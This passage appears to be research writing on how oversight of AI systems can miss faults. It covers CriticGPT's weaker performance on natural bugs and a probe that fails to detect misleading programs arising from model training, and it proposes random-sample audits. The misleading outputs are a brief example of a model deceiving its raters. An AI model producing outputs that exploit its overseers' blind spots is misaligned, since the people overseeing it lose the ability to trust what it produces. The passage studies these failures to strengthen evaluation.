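Developers usually test these remedies on faults that someone already knows about, and a method can do well on those but fail on others. CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

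The gap was larger for the probe Wen and colleagues used to look for signs of bad behaviour inside a model. It scored 99.3% on deliberately trained flaws, where guessing would score 50%, but did no better than chance on the misleading programs from the researchers' own model training.

Suppose 70% of real faults are of kinds a developer has planted to test raters, and raters catch 95% of these but only 10% of the rest. The planted-fault test gives a catch rate of 95%, while the true rate is about 70%. Nearly nine-tenths of the missed faults are of kinds the developer never tested, so training is most likely to reinforce those kinds.

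Planting more varied faults would help. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert bugs that resemble a model's natural mistakes. Researchers could also check a random sample of outputs far more thoroughly than usual. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive evaluations, based on everything that happened, with many cheap ones based on what raters normally see.

A bilingual editor who reads 300 randomly chosen translations can find faults without guessing in advance what they might be. If the editor finds none, probably fewer than 1% of all the translations are faulty, because a rate of 1% would produce a sample with no faults only about 5% of the time. This estimate covers only faults the editor can recognise, and the sample would almost certainly miss a dangerous error that occurs once in 10,000 translations.
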